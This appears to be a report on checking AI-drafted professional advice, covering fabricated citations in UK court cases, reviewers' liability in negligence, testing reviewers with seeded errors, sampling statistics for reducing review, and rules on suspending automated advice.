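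The law centre that instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor couldn't find the cases, the law centre asked her for copies. She supplied a draft reply that called the errors cosmetic, and the supervising solicitor approved it after changing "I" to "we". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. He thought it would have been negligent to use AI without checking its output, but could not determine whether she had done so. This is probably the nearest an English judge has come to the question, though he was deciding who should pay costs, not whether a client had a claim.

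The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before advising a client or going to court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research. In a second case heard alongside Ayinde's, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

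Less than a year later, two experienced solicitors at a large firm, Pinsent Masons, approved an invented rule, according to the High Court's judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026). The firm had applied to transfer several insolvency cases from one practitioner to another, and the judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI system, which supplied the wording of a rule that gave the court this power, but the real rule deals with who may apply for a transfer.

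The system's replies repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the official legislation website. The junior solicitor apparently never did, and didn't tell the two supervisors that AI was involved. The partner, who had over 25 years' experience, assumed the quotation was accurate and replied that the documents were "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory look because the partner had checked it. She had once searched for such a power and found none, but assumed her junior colleague had found something she had missed. The judge looked up the rule and saw that the quotation was false.

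He accepted that neither supervisor meant to mislead him, and that they might have expected a qualified solicitor to quote only from a real source. But he concluded that both should have checked. He made no final findings against anyone and left the investigation to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), to which the firm had reported itself. Pinsent Masons agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs, so this case did not test their rights in negligence either.

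In its August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), the SRA tells solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. It adds that supervisors may themselves be in breach if they miss false citations. According to New Law Journal, the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026. By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Both figures include only what somebody noticed, and a judge or an opponent is much more likely to look up a citation than a client who receives a private letter of advice.

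Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer should independently verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts herself and found the summaries accurate. The opinion's standard for court filings is a review of everything the system produced, including a check for missing authorities and misleading arguments.

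The approach in the contracts example is sensible when the tool is stable and the documents are similar. It becomes risky if the supplier updates the model after the test, or if the contract that matters is unlike the others in the set.

### Checking sources and checking reasoning

Looking up the rule would have exposed the false quotation in the first Pinsent Masons letter, but the second letter needed a check that the provisions it cited supported its explanation. After the judge's query, the junior solicitor used the AI system to draft that explanation. It claimed that the false quotation had been a summary of several parts of the rule, and cited each part. The senior associate checked that the cited provisions were accurate, but they did not support the explanation. The High Court recorded that she was confused about why one of them was there, yet she approved the letter.

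The same thing can happen in an ordinary letter of advice. Suppose a woman bought a house in March 2019 after a surveyor reported that it was dry. She discovers serious damp in June 2024 and asks a solicitor how long she has to sue. The AI draft reads: "Section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980 allows six years for a claim in contract. You discovered the damp in June 2024, so you have until June 2030."

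A reviewer who checks the Act will find that section 5 sets a six-year limit for contract claims, but the six years run from the breach, not its discovery. The breach was the surveyor's bad report in March 2019, so the contract claim expired in March 2025. The client may still have a claim in negligence, for which section 14A allows three years from the date she knew about the damage. That period would end in June 2027, and if she trusts the letter and waits past then, she will lose the negligence claim too.

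To catch the error, the reviewer has to check how the advice gets from the rule to the client's date. She can write the argument as three steps: the law allows six years, the six years began on a certain day, and that day was in June 2024. The citation supports only the first step. She should then ask whether another rule might apply, because checking section 5 would not lead her to section 14A.

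The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, divides the faults in a language model's output into hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Checking sources is a good way to find hallucinations and, if the reviewer reads the whole passage, distortions. But the limitation letter contains faulty reasoning and an omission. A tool for verifying citations automates the easiest part of the work, and a firm that provides one should make sure its reviewers still check for the other faults.

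### Missing history and contraindications

A doctor can confirm that a recommended drug is the standard treatment and still harm the patient by approving it. Suppose an AI system drafts a reply to a woman with a urinary infection and recommends trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. Treatment guidelines support the drug and the dose is right, but she also takes methotrexate for arthritis. Together, the two drugs can stop her bone marrow from making enough blood cells, which can kill her.

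Her family doctor's records may not list the methotrexate, because a hospital clinic prescribes it. The draft then contains no clue that she takes it. The reviewer has to ask what would make the recommended drug dangerous, such as kidney disease, pregnancy, an allergy or another medicine, and look for evidence that someone has ruled each of these out.

In a patient's record, "no known allergies" means that somebody asked the patient, but a blank field may mean that nobody did. A blank is therefore not evidence that the patient has no allergies, though an AI summary can present it that way. The reviewer should check the original record, and ask the patient if it lacks important information. Similar gaps arose in Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals.

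She should also consider diagnoses that the draft doesn't mention. Most of the doctors in Biro's simulation failed to do this for the diabetic child. A negligence claim over that message would probably depend on whether a competent doctor who read the parent's words would have suspected diabetes, so a long, well-written paragraph about stomach viruses would not help the defence.

### The date of the law and the client's facts in tax

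Tax law changes every year, sometimes mid-year, so a draft may describe a real rule that did not apply on the relevant day. Suppose a higher-rate taxpayer sold shares on 20 October 2024 at a taxable gain of £50,000. In December 2026, an adviser reviews an AI-drafted amendment to his tax return. The draft applies the current rate of 24%, for a bill of £12,000, but that rate took effect on 30 October 2024, ten days after the sale. The rate on the day of the sale was 20%, so he owes £10,000.

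Even with the correct date, the answer may be wrong. If the client worked for the company, it was a trading company, and he had owned at least 5% of it for two years, he may qualify for a relief that set the rate at 10%, which would make his bill £5,000. The list of tax rates doesn't show whether he qualifies, so the adviser has to ask him about the company.

Seven UK professional bodies that share a code called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT) issued guidance in January 2026 on using AI under it. In its version, *the application of PCRT to the ethical use of artificial intelligence tools* (2026), the accountancy body ACCA says advisers should treat AI output like the work of a less experienced colleague, check that it reflects current law and confirm that it fits the particular client. For example, a tool built for one type of client, such as wealthy non-residents, may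 have hidden assumptions that make it unreliable for others. ACCA also advises keeping copies of prompts and web pages as evidence of reasonable care.

Some tax software can prepare and submit a return without human review. Tax Adviser's *The ethics of AI* (2026) recommends disabling that option and warns that using AI gives an adviser no defence. The article also predicts that the guidance from the seven professional bodies will inform the views of courts and insurers, even about advisers who belong to none of them. That prediction is reasonable, because a client's lawyer could easily ask why an adviser had not followed the guidance.

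### Evidence for an auditor's conclusion

An auditor must support an opinion on a company's accounts with evidence that would convince someone else. Under international auditing standards, that person is an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit, who should be able to see from the file what the team did, what it found and why it reached its conclusions.

For example, an auditor might ask an AI system which of a company's 400 leases let the landlord end the lease early, and the system might list three. The list alone is weak evidence because it does not show that the system read the other 397 correctly. The auditor can strengthen the evidence by reading the three leases and a random sample of the rest, and by keeping a record of her instructions to the system, its output, which leases she read, and what she found.

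The FRC warns that an auditor's inputs can also spoil the result. If she uploads an outdated memo from last year, the system may give too little weight to what has changed. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* also describes an auditor who relies on a plausible result from a tool that was not built for the task. If the tool in the leases example had been designed to sort contracts by type, its list of termination clauses might look complete but leave some out.

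The FRC's guidance is written for the central teams that build AI tools in audit firms, and it leaves the amount of human review to professional judgement. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* explains that the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the audit's quality under existing standards.

The main text for individual accountants is still a draft. In June 2026 the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five UK and Irish bodies, published a draft *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The CCAB asks accountants to check AI-quoted sources scrupulously and document their judgements. It treats pressure to meet a deadline with unchecked AI output as a threat to professional ethics. If safeguards cannot reduce a threat to an acceptable level, the accountant must decline or stop the work.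 Few other professional texts on AI state so directly when a reviewer should refuse. The CCAB disclosed that it had used AI to help write the draft, which its own specialists then checked.

### Whether a signature makes the reviewer liable for every error

Many professionals worry that once they sign AI-drafted advice, they will be liable for any error in it, even one nobody could have found. The worry has some basis, because an AI system can't be sued or struck off, and its supplier's contract may limit what the firm can recover. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

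In negligence law, a reviewer's signature shows that she took responsibility for the advice, but it does not prove that she was careless. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through cracks in the glass too fine to see. Nobody knew of this danger at the time of the operations in 1947. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Denning warned against judging the accident "with 1954 spectacles". A reviewer who made every check that a competent colleague would have made has the same defence.

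The defence covers errors that a reasonable check would have missed, but not errors that the reviewer missed because the firm gave her too little time. In the Pinsent Masons case, the judge had no doubt that the solicitors were under pressure, but held that this did not excuse a failure to check. A reviewer who lacks the time or the documents should either refuse to sign or state in writing what she has not checked, though it may take some courage to do this to an employer.

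A court can judge staff who followed instructions less harshly than the people who instructed them. In Ayinde's case, the High Court cleared the paralegal who had sent the misleading reply because she had referred every problem to her supervisor or the barrister and followed their instructions.

Clients usually sue the firm, which is liable for its employees' negligence and carries insurance, but an employee can still be personally liable. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a surveyor signed a careless valuation of a house while working for a firm that later collapsed without insurance cover for the claim. The Court of Appeal held that he personally owed the buyer a duty of care, so he had to pay. A reviewer who signs hundreds of letters a week has reason to check whether the firm's policy covers her and whether it would still cover her if the firm closed.

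Regulators can act even when no client has lost anything. The SRA holds supervising solicitors accountable for work done through others, so a reviewer may face an investigation over a letter that the judge corrected before it did harm.

If an error was impossible to find, the client may have no claim against the reviewer, and will bear the loss unless someone else was at fault. The client could argue that the firm should not have used the system for that kind of advice, or that it ignored earlier signs of the fault. Holding the firm responsible seems fairer than holding the reviewer responsible for signing off, because the firm chose the system and could see its results across many clients.

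### Whether refusing to use AI could be negligent

If an AI system gives better advice than a professional does, a client may one day complain that the professional didn't use it. American law has a precedent in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, since a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". In *Helling v Carey* (1974), a court in Washington state held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a cheap and harmless glaucoma test, though hardly any eye doctor tested people under 40.

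An English professional has more protection. Under *Bolam*, she can work without AI as long as a responsible body of her colleagues does the same. She could lose that protection under *Bolitho* if the evidence for a system became so strong that refusing to use it made no sense. Few American courts have followed *Helling*, and juries there still give considerable weight to normal practice.

A client would also have trouble proving causation. He would have to show that the system would probably have been right in his case and that the professional would have followed it. Showing that the system is right more often on average is not enough. The doctors who edited the drafts of Google's medical system worsened more diagnoses than they improved, so a more accurate tool does not guarantee the client a more accurate answer. A radio gave the tugs' captains a forecast they could not get otherwise,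 whereas a wrong AI draft can lead a competent adviser away from an answer she would have reached alone.

This argument will probably succeed first for narrow checks that resemble the glaucoma test. Software that warns of a dangerous drug combination is cheap, and a doctor can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. A doctor who had switched it off would struggle to justify that decision to the woman on methotrexate. The case that a solicitor must let AI draft her advice is much harder to make, particularly if she does careful work without it. She could also answer much of the criticism by writing the advice herself and then using AI to check it for omissions.

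Jurors may be more open to AI than many professionals expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he had followed it than if he had rejected it. They read short written cases without hearing experts or a judge's directions, so real verdicts could differ. A reviewer who overrides the system still has good reason to record why, because the file the client's lawyer requests will probably include the rejected draft.

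## Testing reviewers and deciding how much advice to review

A firm's log of overrides shows what a reviewer changed, but not whether the changes were right or which errors the reviewer missed. To measure both, the firm needs to test reviewers on drafts it already knows to be right or wrong. It can then work out whether review improves its advice and how much of the advice a person has to read.

### Seeded errors and correct drafts

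A seeded error is a known error that the firm puts in a draft to see whether the reviewer catches it. The test works best when she can't tell the seeded draft from her ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) describe such a test at an American hospital. They slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 normal ones into the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six.

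Half of the mammograms in the session showed cancer, compared with about 1% in daily work. The researchers think this accounts for much of the gap, but they can't be certain because the two settings also differed in other ways. Whichever explanation is right, a firm's reviewers will probably do better when they know they are being tested than they do in daily work.

A firm can copy the method by taking a closed case, changing the name and other identifying details, putting an error in the AI draft and adding the draft to the reviewer's queue. Its software must then stop the letter from going out, as the researchers kept the inserted mammograms out of the official reports. The radiologists had agreed to take part without knowing which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a similar exercise called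 "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

The test also needs correct drafts, because without them the firm couldn't tell a good reviewer from one who rejected everything and so caught every seeded error. Correct drafts show how often a reviewer makes a false correction, meaning a change that makes a correct draft wrong. If she does this to three out of 200, the measured rate is 1.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.3%. The firm can get more evidence with little extra work from its log, which records each change she makes. An expert can compare the versions before and after each change without knowing which came first. The log doesn't show which errors she missed, so the firm has to plant some to measure how often that happens.

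Seeded errors should be fairly rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether adding many images with known targets would keep observers alert. Volunteers searched computer images for a faint shape, and the added images raised the share containing one from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, volunteers who saw the added images found more targets than pairs of observers who didn't, but they also reported more that weren't there. Their ability to tell images with a target from images without one didn't clearly improve. A reviewer who meets a seeded error every hour might similarly start "correcting" sound drafts. If she reads 40 drafts a day for 200 days a year, 50 seeded errors a year would give her one every four working days.

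### What a score of 40 out of 50 means

A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 seeded errors has a measured detection rate of 80%. With another 50 errors of the same difficulty, she would probably get a slightly different score. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval for a measured rate p from n seeds:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

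With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval for her catch rate is about 67% to 89%. The firm can be fairly sure that she catches most errors of this kind, but she could be missing anywhere from one in nine to one in three. Eight catches out of ten would give an interval of 49% to 94%, and 160 out of 200 would give 74% to 85%. A firm that can't seed 200 errors for each reviewer can pool the results to judge its reviewers as a group, but it may then overlook one weak reviewer.

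The interval accounts for chance, but not for a mix of seeded errors that differs from the mix the AI system makes. Suppose 30 of the 50 seeded errors were visible on the page, such as a wrong client name or figures that didn't add up, and she caught them all. The other 20 were omissions, such as a missing pension guarantee, and she caught ten. If 80% of the AI system's real errors are omissions, she will catch only about 60% of its errors (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50%). The firm should therefore score each type of error separately and weight the scores by how often the system makes each type.

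Omissions are probably a better test of reviewers than obvious errors, which firms may prefer because they are easy to invent and nobody can dispute the marking. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak tested AI reviewers, but people also have trouble noticing information that isn't on the page.

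Planting errors from the system's past drafts makes a test more realistic than planting invented ones. However, the firm knows only about the errors that somebody caught, so the test will leave out those that are hardest to catch.

### Blind second reviews and later outcomes

In a blind second review, another qualified person reviews the same draft from the same source documents without seeing the first reviewer's decision or edits. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to seed. The firm can also use the overlap between the errors each person found to estimate how many both missed, a method called capture-recapture.

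For example, two reviewers read the same 500 drafts. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If she caught 75% of all the errors, there were 40 in total (30 ÷ 0.75). Together they found 36, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find, which is usually too optimistic. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. If two advisers work from the AI system's summary, both will miss any fact the summary left out, and the estimate will be too low. The firm can reduce this problem by giving the second reviewer the recording or by choosing someone with different experience. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person has to decide who is right,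 since the second reviewer can also be wrong.

Later outcomes can expose errors that both reviewers missed. US federal regulations (eCFR) require laboratories that read cervical smears to check for such errors when a patient has cancer or a severe precancerous change. The laboratory must re-examine any of her smears from the previous five years that were reported as normal and that it can still obtain. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must amend the old report. A financial firm could re-examine its earlier work in the same way when an insurer's letter reveals a guarantee that its advice left out, and a tax firm could do so when the tax authority corrects a return.

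People who know how a case ended tend to find the mistake obvious. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed cancers from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rechecking the mammogram knew about the later cancer. To guard against this, a firm can mix the problem file with ordinary ones and ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to review them all. Even then, outcomes are slow and incomplete evidence. A client who lost a guarantee may never find out, and a fund can fall in value after good advice.

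### When review adds more errors than it removes

The firm can now calculate whether its reviewers improve the advice. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, s the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that she makes wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × s > (1 − e) × f

The correction rate s can't be higher than the detection rate, and will be lower if the reviewer recognises some errors but fixes them badly. For simplicity, assume that she correctly fixes every error she recognises, so s is 60%, and that f is 1.5%. If 2% of drafts are wrong, she removes 1.2 errors per 100 drafts (2 × 0.6) and adds 1.47 (98 × 0.015), so clients would receive fewer wrong letters if the drafts were sent without her review.

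| Drafts wrong before review | Errors removed per 100 drafts | Errors added per 100 drafts | Letters wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.00 | 1.35 | 5.35% |
| 5% | 3.00 | 1.43 | 3.43% |
| 2% | 1.20 | 1.47 | 2.27% |
| 1% | 0.60 | 1.49 | 1.89% |

For this reviewer, the break-even point is a draft error rate of about 2.4%, which is f ÷ (s + f). The doctors whose edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse on balance may have been reviewing drafts with an error rate below their own break-even point.

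The table treats s and f as fixed, but both may change as the system improves. Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and they may also be less likely to change correct drafts. The firm therefore has to repeat its tests after the system improves greatly.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the errors she removes would have cost clients £5,000 each and her false corrections cost £200 each, she prevents £6,000 of losses per 100 drafts and causes £294. Review is then worth keeping, even though it increases the number of errors. Review can also do more harm than good while reducing the number of errors, if she fixes small slips in wording but occasionally deletes an important warning.

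### What changes when AI is more accurate than its reviewers

A firm whose system has passed the break-even point can keep review but change what reviewers may do. For instance, a reviewer who disagrees with a draft could refer it to a colleague instead of rewriting it herself. In the 2% example, she would refer fewer than three drafts in 100. If the colleague's check lowered s slightly, to 55%, but also lowered f to 0.3%, review would remove 1.1 errors per 100 drafts and add about 0.3. The share of wrong letters would fall from 2% to about 1.2%.

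The firm could also give reviewers work they still do better than the system, such as phoning clients to ask about their spending plans.

Part of the case for going further and dropping routine review is that checking can take more time than it saves. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when checking an AI draft stops being worth the time. In one example, a person takes five minutes on average to look for an error and ten minutes to repair it, while an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to deal with. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Lijo assumes that repaired drafts are sound, so allowing for false corrections would raise the threshold. Larger losses lower it. If an error that gets through causes a loss equivalent to 10,000 minutes, which is realistic for a lost pension guarantee, checking is worthwhile once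 more than about one draft in 2,000 is wrong.

Such calculations require the draft error rate, which many firms will estimate from the findings of the same reviewers who miss errors. If 2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers detect 60% of them, the logged error rate will be 1.2%. The firm will think its system is better than it is and may cut review too soon. In Lijo's example, a person who believes the system errs a tenth as often as it does loses 33.5 minutes per task overall, provided the true error rate is above about 8.5%. Someone who makes the opposite mistake loses only seven minutes. A firm that is unsure of its error rate should therefore check too much rather than too little.

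### What a clean sample can show

Once a firm stops reviewing everything, it has to judge its advice from a sample. If reviewers find no errors in 250 randomly chosen letters, the error rate could still be above zero, because the sample might have missed the faulty letters by chance. If a proportion p of all letters is wrong, the chance of drawing 250 sound ones is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that. When reviewers find no errors, dividing three by the number of letters reviewed gives roughly the same upper limit.

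This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they detect only 60%, the upper bound covers only the errors they would have found, and the bound for all errors is 1.2% ÷ 0.6, or about 2%. The detection rate is also uncertain. A firm whose reviewers caught 30 of 50 seeded errors can't rule out a true rate of 46%, which would raise the bound to about 2.6%.

The table shows how many reviews in a row must find no errors for a firm to be 95% confident that its error rate is below a given level.

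| Error rate to rule out | Reviews needed if reviewers catch every error | Reviews needed if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The calculation is valid only if every letter was equally likely to be selected. A manager who picks the 250 easiest files to reach, or lets advisers choose their own, can't use it. The error rate must also have stayed the same throughout the period, so a firm can't combine 150 reviews from before a model update with 100 from after it. The reviews must also be independent, because ten letters to members of one family, based on the same fact-find, provide little more evidence than one.

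A random sample is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If a firm sends 20,000 letters a year and ten of them wrongly tell clients to give up a pension guarantee, a random sample of 250 has only a 12% chance of including any of the ten. If reviewers detect 60% of such errors, the chance that they find one is about 7%. The firm would have to sample more than 5,000 letters for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If reviewers found no errors in the sample of 250, the firm could truthfully say that about 98% or more of its letters are sound, even though ten clients had received the wrong advice.

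### Full, random and risk-based review

The same firm could find the pension errors much more efficiently by reviewing the letters most likely to contain them. If 400 of its letters concern pensions taken out before 2000, and all ten errors are among them, reviewers can read all 400 with little more work than the random sample requires. At a detection rate of 60%, they would expect to catch six errors. But like any flagging rule, this works only if the firm has thought of the risk and its records identify the right letters.

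*GLP-1 RA Prescribing Errors in a Multidisciplinary Digital Weight-Loss Service* (Talay, Vickers and Fuller, 2024) reports what auditors at an Australian online weight-loss service found over six months in 2023. The service used several methods at once to check prescriptions that people had written.

| How auditors chose prescriptions | Checked | Errors confirmed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
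| At random | 2,800 | 115 | 4.1% |
| On suspicion of an error | 490 | 117 | 23.9% |
| From a new prescriber's first 100 consultations | 4,438 | 348 | 7.8% |
| Because software flagged them | 29,595 | 1,074 | 3.6% |

Auditors who followed up a suspicion found almost six times as many errors per file as those who checked at random. Files flagged by the software had slightly fewer errors per file than those chosen at random, though the flags targeted serious errors while the random audits counted errors of every kind. Many of the flags were false alarms because the software did not take into account patients' answers to follow-up questions. Without the random audits, the company might have taken its 29,595 flagged files as a sign of thorough checking. The error rate in the random audits also suggests that the 64,549 prescriptions issued contained roughly 2,650 errors, about 1,000 more than the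 four methods confirmed.

A firm that combines review methods has to weight the results before it quotes an error rate. Suppose it reviews all 400 old-pension letters and finds 20 errors, then reviews a random 200 of the other 19,600 and finds two. The raw rate is 22 in 600, or 3.7%. But two errors in 200 imply about 196 among the 19,600, so the estimate for all 20,000 letters is 216, or 1.1%.

Ordinary review can also make up for AI that fails to flag many errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on food-aid payments in the United States. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could have detected, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 25 met it if the remaining cases also went through ordinary review. The combination was more vulnerable to reviewers mishandling flagged cases, because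 nobody checked those cases again. It would make sense to include some resolved flagged cases in the random sample.

Full review is still best for advice that clients can't reverse and for a new system whose faults nobody knows yet, but only if the firm has enough reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving work and reporting the same output, but stop examining what they approve. Some then approve or reject work in batches. A firm in this position would be better off reviewing a third of its letters properly.

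The US rules on cervical smears combine the approaches. Before patients get their results, a second person must re-read at least 10% of the cases that a laboratory's first readers judged negative. These must include random cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides a day, and each reader has a personal limit that depends on her performance in these checks.

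### Conditions for reducing review

ASIC advises firms to review their automated advice frequently at first, and then to keep monitoring it through periodic and random reviews. How much review is needed depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the advice. ASIC gives no figures, so each firm has to decide when to move from frequent reviews to periodic and random ones.

Factories have used a simple rule for this since the 1940s. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the version that the American statistician Harold Dodge published in 1943. Inspectors check every item until they have passed a set number in a row, then check only a fixed fraction. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything. If i is the required run, k the fraction and p the share of items in which inspectors find defects, the share they check in the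 long run is

k ÷ (k + (1 − k)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The amount of review adjusts to the quality of the work without anyone having to decide on each change. A firm that required 100 clean drafts in a row and then checked 10% would end up reviewing 95% of its drafts if reviewers found errors in 5% of them, 23% if they found errors in 1%, and 12% if they found errors in 0.2%.

Dodge's rule has a serious flaw for AI-drafted advice because it depends on the errors that reviewers find. A reviewer who approves everything will reach 100 clean drafts and qualify for less review. The firm should count a clean run only if its reviewers met a minimum detection rate on seeded errors in the same period. A run of 100 is also too short to rule out error rates below 3% if reviewers catch every error, or below 5% if they catch 60%.

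A firm could reasonably reduce review of one kind of advice once it has enough reviews that found no errors to rule out the highest error rate it will accept, after allowing for its reviewers' measured detection rate. It should set that error rate and the sample size beforehand, because a manager who has seen the results could choose a standard to fit them. The ICO similarly expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance. The reviews should all cover the current version of the system and the kind of client it will continue to advise. The firm should keep reviewing every draft, even after a good record, where a single error could irreversibly ruin a client.

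The firm should also reduce review in steps, perhaps from all drafts to half and then to a tenth, with a fresh set of clean reviews at each step. Hryniewicz describes factory plans with several levels of this kind, and Utah built phases into its prescription-renewal pilot. The firm should always keep some random review, because without it the firm would have no reliable way to notice that the system had got worse.

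### Conditions for restoring review

Under Dodge's rule, inspectors return to full inspection after a single defect. Hryniewicz considers this the rule's weakest point because inspectors may have to switch constantly between full inspection and sampling. In a later version, they return to full inspection only if they find a second defect within a set number of items. Another version adds an immediate check of the next four items, in case the process has suddenly deteriorated. A firm could use the stricter rule for errors that would seriously harm a client and a more lenient version for minor errors.

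The firm should also act when something important changes, even if no errors have appeared. ASIC wants closer scrutiny after any change to an algorithm, and recommends running test scenarios to check the quality of the new advice. A firm can keep a set of old cases, including the 62-year-old with the pension guarantee, and run them through each new version. Its contract should require the supplier to tell the firm about any update to the language model, so that it knows when to run the tests.

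| What has happened | What the firm should review in full |
|---|---|
| The supplier or firm has changed the model, its instructions or its source documents | All advice that the change could affect |
| A law or product has changed | Advice that relies on the old terms |
| The firm has started to advise a new kind of client | Advice to those clients |
| Reviewers have found one serious error, or two minor ones close together | That kind of advice |
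| Reviewers' detection rate has fallen below the minimum | Any advice for which the firm reduced review on the strength of their clean results |
| One reviewer has failed her seeded tests | Her approvals, with a colleague doing the review |

The US smear-testing rules in the eCFR set out a fuller procedure for the last of these. Everyone who reads smears takes a ten-slide test each year and needs 90% to pass. Anyone who fails takes another test within 45 days. If they fail again, the laboratory must retrain them and have someone re-examine all their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail that too, they must stop reading smears until they have had at least 35 hours of further training and passed another test.

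The retests are important because ten slides are too few to measure a reader's accuracy reliably. If every slide counted equally, a reader who was right 90% of the time would fail a ten-slide test about one time in four, and one who was right 80% of the time would pass more than a third of the time. A firm that removed an adviser after one bad score on ten seeded letters would often remove a competent one.

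Restoring full review requires more reviewers. The firm with 20,000 letters a year sends about 80 each working day. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, full review needs nearly 27 hours of work a day, or about four reviewers, while a 10% sample needs less than half of one reviewer's time. A firm that has cut its team to one reviewer can restore full review in name only, because she will have about five minutes for each letter. Unless the firm can quickly bring back other qualified reviewers, it will have to send fewer letters.

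## When errors should suspend an AI advice system

When a firm suspends an AI system, it stops the system from giving some or all of its advice until certain conditions are met. This goes further than returning to full review, which keeps the system in use and relies on people to catch the errors. A firm needs to decide in advance which errors justify suspension. Each day of delay can harm more clients, but suspending too readily leaves other clients without advice they need.

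### Legal triggers in Australia, Bahrain, Singapore and the EU

ASIC expects firms that provide automated advice to have controls for suspending it when an error in the algorithm is likely to cause a client loss or a breach of the Corporations Act, Australia's main law on financial services. An error that leaves a required warning out of a letter could therefore count even if the client loses nothing. The firm should start work on the error immediately and give no advice until it has fixed it. ASIC separates what firms "must" do by law from what it "expects", and suspension is an expectation. A firm can try to meet its legal duties in another way, but ASIC is then more likely to ask questions.

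ASIC's guidance suits software that follows fixed rules. A mistake in one of those rules is a systematic error, which has one cause and recurs for every client in the same circumstances. A language model also makes scattered errors. If 1% of its letters are unsuitable and the firm sends hundreds a day, some client is always likely to lose money, and on a literal reading of the guidance the system could never operate. A more workable approach is to suspend advice as soon as the firm finds a harmful systematic error, and to suspend it for scattered errors once they exceed a limit. ASIC has not endorsed this reading, so a firm that relies on it should record the limit and its reasons before anything goes wrong.

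Bahrain's central bank turned a very similar expectation into a binding rule. *Design of Algorithm* (2019), part of its rulebook, requires firms to be able to suspend advice if an error is likely to cause client loss or to breach the law or the client's agreement. They must also be able to suspend it when two or more answers to the risk questions conflict, as when a client says he can't afford any loss and then chooses the portfolio with the highest growth. This presumably stops the advice to that client alone. ASIC deals with the same problem by having the firm query his answers or turn him away. But if dozens of clients contradict themselves on the same two questions, the questions are probably badly worded, which is a fault in the firm's system.

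Singapore proposed a lower threshold. According to OpenGov Asia, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) suggested in a consultation on digital advice that firms should have controls to suspend advice if they detect an error or bias in the algorithm. The proposal did not mention client loss. This would let a firm act without first estimating losses, but with a language model, an error as minor as a misspelt surname could trigger suspension.

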